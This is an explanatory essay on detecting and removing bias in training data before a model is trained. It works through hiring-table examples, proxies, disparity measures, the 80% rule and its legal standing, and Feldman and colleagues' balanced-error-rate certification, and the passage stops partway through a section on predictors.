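# Detecting and removing bias in training data before a model is built, and what this achieves when the model is closed

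## Biased training data and the ways a model can be closed

In research on fairness in machine learning, pre-processing means changing training data before anyone trains a model on it, so that the model will treat groups of people more equally. Some methods change the recorded outcomes. Others give certain records more weight, draw a new sample from the records, or alter the information about each person. All of them change the data and not the training software, which makes them attractive to people who cannot see or change the model. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) describes pre-processing as useful to those who have the training data but not necessarily the model. However, a model can be inaccessible for quite different reasons, and some of them make the training data inaccessible too.

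### How a model learns from hiring records

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagine an employment bureau that has kept records of job candidates for years and now wants to automate part of the matching between candidates and jobs. A match counts as successful if the company hired the applicant. Their sample has ten people in it:

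| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | Hired |
| M | Native | University | Board | Hired |
| M | Native | High school | Board | Hired |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Hired |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | Rejected |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected |
| F | Native | High school | Education | Rejected |
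| F | Native | None | Healthcare | Hired |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected |
| F | Native | High school | Board | Hired |

The last column is the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. "Hired" is the favourable label, the one that benefits the person. The other columns are features, which the model uses to predict the label. Training searches for a rule that predicts the label correctly for as many records as possible. The bureau then applies the rule to new applicants, who have no label yet. A model that sorts people into categories this way is a classifier.

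Sex is the protected attribute here, meaning the characteristic used to compare groups for unfair treatment. Ethnicity could also serve. In *AI Fairness 360*, the paper that introduced IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) note that no attribute is protected everywhere and that the choice depends on the application. In the table, four of the five men and two of the five women got the job.

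Suppose the bureau deletes the sex column and trains a crude model that uses only job type and predicts, for each type, whatever happened to most of its applicants. The model predicts hiring for board and healthcare jobs and rejection for education jobs, which agrees with nine of the ten records. Applied to the same ten people, it accepts all five men and two of the five women. The gap between men's and women's hiring rates therefore grows from 40 percentage points to 60, although the model never had access to anyone's sex. This happens because everyone who applied for a job in education was a woman, and three of the four board applicants were men.

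Job type is acting as a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Waller and colleagues give the example of an insurer that does not use race but does use a customer's address and whether the customer smokes, both of which may correlate strongly with race. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood to discriminate by race or class. Kamiran and Calders use the term "redlining effect" for discrimination that survives the removal of the protected attribute. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects "fairness through unawareness", the older idea that a model is fair if it does not receive the protected attribute, for the same reason. Real datasets can also contain more proxies than a table of ten rows. The dataset researchers use most often, an extract from the 1994 US census,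 covers 48,842 people in 15 columns, and a proxy there may be a combination of features that nobody would spot by eye.

### Where the bias comes from

Past decisions are the most obvious source of bias in training data. If managers preferred men, the label "hired" records that preference along with the applicants' merits, and a model that reproduces the label well will reproduce the preference too. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) sets out this danger for American discrimination law. Data can also be biased because it includes too few people from a group. Waller and colleagues trace the bias against women in an Amazon recruiting tool to the small number of women the company had previously hired. Poor measurement distorts the records when what is counted differs from what matters, as when arrests are used to measure crime and the police patrol some communities more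 heavily than others. Finally, proxies let a model tell groups apart even if every entry is accurate.

The right fix depends on the source of the bias. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes an engineer whose smile detector fails more often on women. The engineer fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same approach with a model that learns from human ratings of job candidates, but it doesn't help because the ratings themselves are biased, and adding more women's records adds more biased ratings.

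### Three places to intervene

Researchers group the remedies by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data. For example, the employment bureau could give extra weight to the records of women who got the job, so that the weighted hiring rates of men and women are equal, and then train an ordinary model.

In-processing changes the training itself. For instance, a developer can add fairness to the training objective. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) formalizes this as finding the model with the smallest error among those that stay within a tolerance for unfairness. The developer must be able to access and change that objective.

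Post-processing changes a model's outputs without changing the data or the trained model. An employer might set different cut-off scores for men and women, or overturn rejections of women whose scores fall just short. According to the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), this requires the model's predictions and each person's protected attribute, but not access to the model's inner workings.

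In-processing is the most popular method among researchers. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one. Bellamy and colleagues base the choice of method on what a person can change. Someone who can modify the training data can use pre-processing, someone who can modify the learning procedure can use in-processing, and someone who has only a finished model that cannot be opened can use only post-processing.

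Pre-processing is also attractive for legal reasons. Kamiran and Calders want a model that does not use the protected attribute when it makes a prediction, because an employer may have to answer for a decision that openly depended on an applicant's sex. Their methods use the attribute only to prepare the data, whereas separate cut-off scores for men and women use it in every decision.

### What "closed" can mean

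People say that a model "cannot be inspected" in at least three situations, and the prospects for pre-processing are different in each.

A data producer prepares and releases data, and a data consumer trains a model on it. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) uses the example of a credit bureau that supplies data to a bank, with a government authority overseeing both. The bureau cannot inspect the bank's model because it does not exist yet. Several firms unknown to the bureau may also build models from the data. Any model later trained on the treated data is called a downstream model.

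McNamara and colleagues assume that the bureau cannot trust the bank, which wants accurate predictions of who will repay and may care little about fairness. In their scheme, the bureau passes each person's features through a function that removes information about the protected attribute, and the bank receives only the cleaned version. The bank combines this with its own labels, which record who repaid earlier loans. The bureau never needs to see the labels, so the scheme can work even when they are a business secret.

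Pre-processing is the only one of the three interventions that a data producer can use, because someone else controls the training and the outputs. Researchers therefore have high hopes for it. Much of their work concerns representations, which are re-encodings of the data that a producer releases in place of the original features. *FARE* (2022) says the key promise is that any classifier a consumer trains on the representation will have favourable fairness, even if the consumer has never heard of fairness or is trying to discriminate. According to *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023), a producer who has made the representation fair can release it to any consumer "without concern". *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) quotes and disputes an earlier version of the promise, which was that the cleaned data work "in a blackbox fashion" with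 every classification algorithm.

*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) describes a data manager who distributes treated or synthetic data to users without knowing what models they will fit. Those users would then protect fairness "unwittingly", without using any fairness technique themselves.

**The customer.** When an employer subscribes to screening software, the model already exists and belongs to the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in which job applicants allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, Workday told the court that more than 11,500 organisations use its software (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The applicants challenge three features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications match and bring up past applicants. According to Workday, two companies built these features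 and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

An employer that uses a vendor's model holds its own applicants' files and hiring decisions. It can measure disparities in these records and reweigh or relabel them, but this won't change the model, which the vendor has already trained on other records. Only someone who holds the vendor's training data can apply pre-processing to it, and they would then have to retrain the model. The employer's records can affect the model only if the vendor agrees to train on them.

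The customer can adjust the outputs. Nielsen (2020) argues in *Practical Fairness* that people do have to improve models they know nothing about, since even governments deploy proprietary software. The customer can also change the inputs before sending them to the vendor, for example by blanking out names or addresses. This resembles pre-processing but differs because no training follows, so the model keeps applying the rule it has already learned. Alternatively, the customer can drop the vendor and train a model on its own treated records, which makes pre-processing possible but means the model is no longer closed.

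Rejected applicants have access to neither the model nor the data, and journalists and academic researchers usually don't either. These outsiders may be unable to establish even that a model was involved. Hale reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026) that one man suing Workday accuses its software of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims against the company, as Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). That November Workday asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. Members of the group have to show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday argues that there is no evidence that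 its AI scored them.

Outsiders who do not hold the training data cannot pre-process it. They can press someone who does hold it to treat it, and they can try to find out how the model behaves. Sometimes they have black-box access, which means they can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. The auditor Ferrara has in mind for hiring and credit has more access, and sees the applicants' features, their protected attributes and the resulting ranking, but not the function that produced the scores. A regulator may start as an outsider and then obtain the training data by legal order. It could then examine the data, but treating its copy would not change any decisions until someone trained a new model on that copy.

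### The argument for treating the data

The most ambitious argument for pre-processing is that someone who treats the data properly doesn't need to see the model, because any model trained on records from which unfairness has been removed will make fair decisions. This argument depends on five premises, all of which must be true.

1. *The measured disparity is the unfairness that ought to go.* Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the difference between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes. In the hiring table that difference is 40 percentage points, and the aim of the treatment is to bring it to zero.

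2. *The treatment removes the disparity, including whatever part of it travels through proxies.* For the bureau it would not be enough to delete the sex column, since job type can take over its work. After the treatment, neither job type nor any combination of the remaining features should lead a model back to the old difference between men and women.

3. *A model trained on the treated data inherits their parity*, that is, the equal rates of favourable outcomes. Kamiran and Calders put this cautiously. They think it "likely" that a model will discriminate less, or not at all, if its training data are free of discrimination, and they go on to test this by experiment. The data producer who releases a representation to strangers needs the stronger claim that it holds for every downstream model.

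4. *The model meets the same population in use, with inputs prepared in the same way.* Suresh and Guttag distinguish the population on which developers build and test a model from the one on which people later use it, and the premise takes the two to match. As for the inputs, the credit bureau in McNamara and colleagues' scheme must pass every new loan applicant through the same cleaning function before the bank decides. Relabelling and reweighing ask less here, because they leave the features alone, and Kamiran and Calders accordingly evaluate their models on unmodified data.

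5. *The treated data are all that the model learns from.* The bank trains on the cleaned features and its own repayment records. It does not add a file of home addresses that it bought elsewhere, and it does not start from a model that another company has already trained on untreated data.

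## How a disparity in a dataset is measured

A pre-processing method removes the disparity its user chooses to measure, so the choice of measure determines what the method can achieve. The two most common measures are both calculated from the rate of favourable outcomes in each group. In hiring records, this rate is the share of the group's applicants who were hired.

### Differences and ratios

The parity difference is one group's rate minus the other's. Kamiran and Calders, who simply call it "discrimination", subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the advantaged group's. For the men and women in their hiring table, this gives:

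parity difference = 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points

Zero means the rates are equal, which researchers call demographic parity. A negative value means the supposedly disadvantaged group did better. The formula also works on a model's predictions if one counts predicted outcomes instead of recorded ones. The 60-point disparity for the crude model based on job type was calculated this way.

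The impact ratio divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the advantaged group's:

impact ratio = 2/5 ÷ 4/5 = 0.5

A disparity between two groups in a dataset can be measured by dividing the rate at which the disadvantaged group gets a good outcome, such as a job, by the rate for the other group. If women got jobs at half the rate of men, the ratio is 0.5, and a ratio of 1 means parity. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) count a dataset as having "disparate impact" if its ratio is 0.8 or lower, a threshold they took from American employment law.

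In the extract from the 1994 US census, the favourable label is an income above $50,000. About 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women have it, so the parity difference is 19.45 points and the impact ratio is about 0.36. Judged by the difference, the census data are less unequal than the ten applicants. Judged by the ratio, they are more unequal. The disagreement is sharper when rates are very low or very high:

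| Data | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group | Parity difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten applicants | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 0.50 |
| Census extract | 10.9% | 30.4% | 19.45 points | 0.36 |
| A prize that few win | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 0.50 |
| A test that most pass | 80% | 99% | 19 points | 0.81 |

The prize's ratio is well below the 0.8 threshold with a gap of one point, while the test's ratio is above it with a gap of 19 points. The threshold allows a gap of up to one fifth of the higher rate, which is 0.4 points if the higher rate is 2% and 19.8 points if it is 99%.

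The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. On the test, 20% of one group and 1% of the other fail, so members of the disadvantaged group are twenty times as likely to fail, although the ratio of pass rates looks acceptable. Counting failures instead of passes changes only the sign of the parity difference. The choice of measure and outcome matters a great deal to someone who adjusts the data only until they pass a threshold, but not to someone who wants exact parity, since the difference reaches zero when the ratio reaches 1.

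### Where the 80% rule comes from

The legal idea behind the rule, known as disparate impact, goes back to the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled the requirements unlawful anyway. It read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, as also forbidding practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

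The 80% figure came later, in 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies compare the groups' selection rates and generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive made the pool of applicants unusual.

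Even a clear failure of the rule does not settle a case. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, observe that many attempts to make models fair nevertheless refer to the rule as a measure of legal compliance. They illustrate the calculation with selection rates of 67% for Black applicants and 90% for white applicants, which give a ratio of 0.74. The rule is an even weaker guide to legal compliance when it is applied to training data, because the guidelines concern the selection procedure an employer uses, and a model may select people at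 quite different rates from those in its training data.

The rule's official standing is now weak. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, while noting that they were still in effect. The opinion argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The opinion treats disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It does not address age discrimination, the basis of the large group claim against Workday.

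The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still lose disparate impact cases. The EEOC nonetheless plans to withdraw its interpretive guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for the final action and January 2027 for it to take effect. The EEOC then sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It apparently had not published a final rule by early December 2026.

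Withdrawal would not repeal the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the statute as one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account for automated hiring. Burrows thinks any screening tool should still be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

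The Justice Department's reasoning could also make pre-processing legally risky. Under the opinion, even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that reweighed its records by race to even out hiring rates would have that purpose. Courts don't have to follow the opinion, but the legal advantage of using the protected attribute only during data preparation looks less secure than it did when Kamiran and Calders proposed the approach.

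### Small groups

Neither measure reflects how many people are in each group. If the employer had assigned the six jobs among the ten applicants by lottery, men would still have received at least four of them 26% of the time. A 40-point gap in a table this small is therefore weak evidence that sex affected the outcome.

Kamiran and Calders describe the standard test, which divides the parity difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. For the ten applicants, the result is about 1.3, below the threshold of about 1.9 for a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. If 40 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women had got jobs, the parity difference and the impact ratio would be the same, but the result would be 4.4. The result for the census extract is about 55.

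The test shows whether a gap is likely to be due to chance, but not whether it is large. With 10,000 people in each group, a one-point gap between rates of 1% and 2% is nearly six standard errors, which is highly significant. Kamiran and Calders measure severity by the difference itself and assume plenty of data. That assumption is reasonable for the census but not for an employer with a few dozen hires a year.

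The 80% rule is particularly unreliable for small groups. If two groups of ten applicants each have a 50% chance of selection, the lower observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the higher one 56% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* shows that the rule can often indicate a disparity when the groups have equal chances and miss one when their chances differ. The guidelines' exception for small numbers partly addresses this problem. Feldman and colleagues note that their definition of disparate impact does not account for statistical significance.

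### Measures of dependence

Differences and ratios suit two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. If there are five ethnic groups, or the outcome is one of several salary bands, it can be easier to measure how strongly the protected attribute and the label depend on each other. Mutual information does this by comparing how often each combination of group and outcome occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent:

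mutual information = sum over all combinations of p(group, outcome) × log₂ [ p(group, outcome) ÷ ( p(group) × p(outcome) ) ]

In the hiring table, men who got a job make up 0.4 of the records. Half the applicants are men and 0.6 of all applicants got a job, so that share would be 0.3 if sex and hiring were independent. This combination contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.17 bits. Adding the contributions of the other three combinations gives a total of 0.12 bits. The uncertainty about whether a random applicant got a job is 0.97 bits, so knowing the person's sex removes about an eighth of it.

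Mutual information is zero exactly when every group has the same distribution of outcomes, so with two groups and two outcomes it is zero exactly when the parity difference is. However, it does not show which group is worse off, and few employers or judges would know how to interpret a value such as 0.12 bits. Kamiran and Calders accept that mutual information or a ratio would be about as defensible as the difference they chose. Mutual information can also be used to check whether the other features contain information about sex, though researchers often prefer the balanced error rate for that.

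### Combined groups

The hiring table also records ethnicity, and combining it with sex changes the picture:

| Applicants hired | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-native | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Both | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

The gap by ethnicity is 58 points, larger than the gap by sex. The gap between native men and non-native women is 100 points, and the impact ratio is zero. Someone who checked only sex would see that women did badly but miss that native women did much better than non-native women.

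Measuring sex and ethnicity separately can even hide a disparity between combined groups. In a dataset with four groups of equal size, native men and non-native women might get jobs 80% of the time, and native women and non-native men 40% of the time. Men and women would then both have a rate of 60%, as would native and non-native applicants. The parity difference would be zero for both sex and ethnicity, even though half the applicants are twice as likely to get a job as the other half. A method that equalizes the rates between the sexes and then between the ethnic groups would have nothing to correct.

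Checking every combination soon produces tiny groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, and in most companies' records many of these would contain a handful of people or none. Some would show a low impact ratio by chance. In the table of ten, a lottery would have left out both non-native women 13% of the time.

Most early methods simplify the comparison when there are more than two groups. Kamiran and Calders merge everyone outside the disadvantaged group into a single second group. Feldman and colleagues compare each minority separately with a majority group and do not address joint discrimination among several groups. The federal guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, which need not be the majority, so the same data can pass one version of the 80% rule and fail the other.

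### Gaps that another feature explains

A dataset can show a large disparity even when nobody treated the groups differently. Suppose a university has two departments. Department A admits 60% of both the women and the men who apply, and department B admits 20% of both. Of 100 women, 20 apply to A and 80 to B. Of 100 men, 80 apply to A and 20 to B. Overall, the university admits 28% of the women and 52% of the men.

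| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to A (60%) | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Admitted to B (20%) | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Admitted overall | 28 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

The parity difference is 24 points and the impact ratio is 0.54. The whole disparity arises because women apply mostly to the department that is harder to enter. Similarly, in 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study, but a comparison within departments showed a small, statistically significant bias in favour of women.

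Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), argue that pre-processing should remove only the part of a gap that a feature such as the choice of department cannot explain. They split the total gap in admission rates between women and men into an explained part and a "bad" part. They estimate each department's unbiased admission rate as the average of its rates for women and men. The explained part is the gap that would remain if every department admitted both sexes at that average rate and people applied to the same departments as before, and the bad part is the rest of the total.

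In one of their examples, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to medicine or computer science. 80% of the women and 20% of the men apply to medicine, and the rest apply to computer science. Medicine admits 15% of its female applicants and 25% of its male applicants, and computer science admits 35% and 45%. Overall, 19% of women and 41% of men get in, a gap of 22 points. Averaging the women's and men's rates gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. If each program admitted both sexes at its average rate, 24% of women and 36% of men would get in. The choice of program therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and the other 10 are classed as bad.

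Žliobaitė and colleagues average women's and men's admission rates within each programme because a programme's overall rate can itself reflect bias. Medicine's overall rate is low partly because the programme has so many female applicants and is biased against them. Using the overall rates, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would count some of that bias as explained, raising the explained part to 15.6 points and lowering the bad part to 6.4. Averaging assumes that women and men are equally capable within each programme, and that a programme can admit everyone who qualifies. Žliobaitė and colleagues concede that a fixed number of places would call for a different calculation.

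The university with two departments is the strongest case for subtracting explained gaps. Bringing the 24-point gap to zero would mean turning about 12 of the women's rejections into admissions and 12 of the men's admissions into rejections. As long as A stayed easier to enter than B, at least one department would then favour women over men. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination, and see the same danger in the census data, where men work 42.4 hours a week on average and women 36.4. Equalizing their incomes would mean assigning men lower incomes than women for the same hours. Separating explained from unexplained gaps also helps to locate the problem. If both departments already treat applicants alike, relabelling their decisions is a poor substitute for finding out why so few women apply to A.

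A feature that explains a disparity may itself be part of the discrimination. In the hiring table, everyone who applied for a board job got one, including the only woman. In healthcare, one of two men and the only woman succeeded. All three applicants for education jobs were women, and all were rejected. Women did at least as well as men in the two job types where they can be compared, so job type seems to explain the whole 40-point gap. But job type is also the proxy that widened the gap to 60 points after the bureau deleted the sex column. The figures would be the same whether women freely chose education jobs or the bureau steered them there.

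The same problem arises in Griggs. Duke Power's rule did not distinguish between Black and white workers with the same diploma and test score, so a calculation that accepted these as explanations would have shown little or no unexplained disparity. The Supreme Court found the requirements unlawful because they had too little to do with the job. An explanation therefore needs its own justification, which Title VII requires the employer to provide. The Office of Legal Counsel would make this much easier by presuming that school diplomas, aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job.

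Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot be used to determine which features count as explanations, and leave the decision to the law or to experts in the field. They would accept working hours, but not whether someone is recorded as a "wife" or a "husband", because that is nearly the same information as sex. They also assume that the historical records contain no hidden discrimination through proxies, which is a strong assumption for hiring records. Adding more explanatory features makes a disparity harder to measure, because with enough of them every applicant is in a category of one and there is no gap left to measure.

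It seems best to report both the total gap and the gap that remains after conditioning on other features, and to name those features. Subtracting the part of the gap they explain, without justifying the choice of features, assumes that they do not themselves reflect bias.

### Why equalized odds needs predictions

Some definitions of fairness concern a model's mistakes, so the training data alone is not enough to check them. The best known, equalized odds, requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in each group. The true positive rate is the share of people with a favourable label who also receive a favourable prediction. The false positive rate is the share of people with an unfavourable label who receive a favourable prediction.

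The crude model based on job type correctly predicted a job for all four men and both women who got one, so the true positive rate is 100% for each sex. It also predicted a job for the one rejected man, but for none of the three rejected women. The false positive rate is 100% for men and 0% for women, so the model violates equalized odds.

Equalized odds compares a model's predictions with the labels, so it can't be measured from a dataset alone. Treating the labels as their own predictions would give every group in any dataset a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, however biased the decisions behind them. Two models trained on the same records can also make different mistakes, so a dataset has no single value for equalized odds. A data producer can measure it only by training a model, and the result may not hold for the model a customer trains later. Using equalized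 odds also means treating the recorded outcomes as correct, which is doubtful if biased managers decided them.

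## Finding group information hidden in other features

The simplest way to treat training data is to delete the protected attribute. Kamiran and Calders tested this with a decision tree, a model that sorts people by asking a series of questions about their features. They trained the tree with and without the protected attribute and measured the parity difference in its predictions each time:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | With it | Without it |
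|---|---|---|---|
| US census extract | Sex | 16.48 points | 16.65 points |
| Dutch census | Sex | 34.91 points | 17.92 points |
| Communities and crime | Share of Black residents | 40.14 points | 38.07 points |
| German credit | Age | 11.09 points | 9.32 points |

Deleting the column nearly halved the disparity in the Dutch data, had little effect on two of the other datasets and made the US census result slightly worse. The difference probably comes from what the remaining columns contain. The US census extract keeps its relationship column, where the entries "husband" and "wife" reveal sex. The communities data cover 1,994 American communities, each labelled by whether it has a high rate of violent crime. They include more than a hundred other figures for each community, which gave the tree plenty of substitutes for the deleted column.

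The Dutch dataset has only 13 columns, and its label is whether a person has a prestigious occupation. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of which columns depend directly on one another, to these data. In the network, occupation depended directly on sex, education and economic status. The other columns apparently carried only part of the connection between sex and occupation, so removing the sex column took information away from the tree. They still carried enough to leave a gap of almost 18 points.

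One can also delete the proxies. Kamiran and Calders removed the columns most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, one after another. This reduced both disparity and accuracy, and nearly all their other methods offered a better trade-off between the two. Checking columns one at a time can also miss those that reveal the protected attribute only in combination.

### Guessing the group from everything else

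Feldman and colleagues designed a test that considers all the columns together, for cases where the decision process is undisclosed. In their example, Alice, an employer, uses an algorithm to choose whom to hire. Bob has to check whether it could have a disparate impact, but he can see only the data it works on. He therefore tries to predict each applicant's sex from the other features. If even the best possible predictor does no better than chance, the features contain nothing that would let Alice's algorithm accept men and women at different rates.

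Bob can't judge his predictor by its ordinary error rate. If 90 of 100 applicants are men, he can guess "man" every time and be wrong only 10% of the time without having learned anything. The balanced error rate avoids this by averaging the error rates in the two groups:

balanced error rate = ½ × (share of men guessed to be women + share of women guessed to be men)

A predictor that always guesses "man" is wrong about none of the men and all of the women, so its balanced error rate is 0.5. Guessing by coin toss also gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 0. To train a predictor for this measure, Bob gives extra weight to mistakes about the smaller group, so that both groups count equally.

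In the table of ten job applicants, Bob could guess "woman" for everyone who applied for a job in education and "man" for everyone else. He would be right about all five men and wrong about two of the five women, so his balanced error rate would be 0.2.

### The largest gap a model can produce

The balanced error rate puts a limit on the parity difference of every model that uses the same features. To see why, suppose a model accepts some share of the men and some share of the women. Bob can turn this model into a predictor of sex by guessing "man" whenever it accepts someone and "woman" whenever it rejects someone. He will be wrong about the men it rejects and the women it accepts:

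balanced error rate = ½ × (1 − men's acceptance rate + women's acceptance rate)

The parity difference is the men's acceptance rate minus the women's, so this rearranges to:

parity difference = 1 − 2 × balanced error rate

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove this identity. Since any model can serve as a predictor of sex in this way, and no predictor can beat the lowest achievable balanced error rate, it follows that:

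parity difference of any model ≤ 1 − 2 × lowest achievable balanced error rate

In the hiring table, the lowest possible balanced error rate from job type alone is 0.2, so the limit is 60 points, the same gap that the crude model based on job type produced. If a model can also use ethnicity and education, the lowest rate drops to 0.1, because one of the women is the only applicant without a degree or diploma. The limit then rises to 80 points, which a model would reach by rejecting that woman and the three education applicants and accepting everyone else.

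The limit can also be calculated without training a predictor. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) shows that it equals the total variation distance between the groups. Calculating this distance means finding the difference between the share of men and the share of women who have each possible combination of features, adding up these differences without their signs, and halving the total. For job type, the shares differ by 40 points for board jobs, 20 for healthcare and 60 for education. These add up to 120, so the distance is 60 points. With many columns there are far too many combinations to count this way, so Bob needs a predictor.

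The limit is useful to a data producer because it depends only on the features, not on the label or the training method, so it applies even to models that haven't been built yet. Certificates for representations are based on it. But it assumes that the people the model is later used on resemble those in the data.

### From a gap to the 80% rule

Feldman and colleagues wanted to certify that a dataset could not lead to a violation of the 80% rule, which concerns a ratio. They write β for the share of the disadvantaged group that a model selects. The model breaks the rule if β is no more than 0.8 times the other group's rate, so the other group's rate must be at least 1.25β. This means a gap of at least β/4. Putting that gap into the identity gives the threshold:

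balanced error rate ≤ ½ × (1 − β/4) = 1/2 − β/8

If β is 0.2, the threshold is 0.475. A model that selects 20% of the women breaks the rule if it selects at least 25% of the men, and its balanced error rate as a predictor of sex is then at most 0.475. If Bob knows that every predictor of sex has a balanced error rate above 0.475, the gap between the two selection rates must be less than five percentage points, so the model passes.

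In practice, Bob trains a predictor, measures its balanced error rate, estimates β from the recorded outcomes and certifies the data if the error rate is above the threshold. Feldman and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee about any classifier. But β is a property of the model that Alice eventually uses, and it may differ from the selection rate in the old records. The guarantee that the gap is below five points means something quite different when the model selects fewer people:

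| Women selected | Men selected, at most just under | Impact ratio, at worst just above | Threshold needed for the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.67 | 0.4875 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.49375 |
| 1% | 6% | 0.17 | 0.49875 |

Suppose an employer's past records show a selection rate of 20%, and the data pass with a balanced error rate just above 0.475. The employer then uses the same features to fill a sought-after post and selects about 1% of the women. It could select men at nearly six times that rate even though the data passed. The certificate therefore holds for any training method, but not for every selection rate.

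Feldman and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the bound becomes "vacuous" as β approaches zero. They add that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the disadvantaged group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect. Menon and Williamson likewise show that a model's balanced error rate can be arbitrarily close to 0.5 even when its impact ratio is arbitrarily low.

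A stricter threshold is hard to apply. At a selection rate of 1%, Bob would have to distinguish a balanced error rate of 0.49875 from one of 0.5. Even with 80,000 people in each group, the standard error of a balanced error rate near 0.5 can be as large as 0.00125, which equals the difference between the two rates. Few employers have enough applicants to tell them apart.

Menon and Williamson propose a test whose threshold does not depend on β. It uses a weighted error, which for the 80% rule is 4/9 of the share of men guessed to be women plus 5/9 of the share of women guessed to be men. A model satisfies the rule exactly when this error is at least 4/9. Selecting 1% of women and 6% of men gives about 0.42, which is below the threshold, so the test detects the violation that the balanced error rate misses.

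To certify a whole dataset this way, Bob would have to show that no predictor scores below 4/9. This is a strict requirement, because guessing "woman" for everyone already scores 4/9 and no predictor may improve on that. Even one rare feature that is much more common among men would violate it. In the census extract, for example, a model that selected only people listed as "husband" would have an impact ratio close to zero. A cap on the parity difference is more realistic for most datasets, but it does not limit the ratio between two small selection rates.

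### The predictor and the trainer

The theorem refers to the lowest balanced error rate that any predictor could achieve, but Bob knows only the rate his own predictor achieved. If his predictor is weak, he will overestimate the lowest rate and may certify unsafe data.

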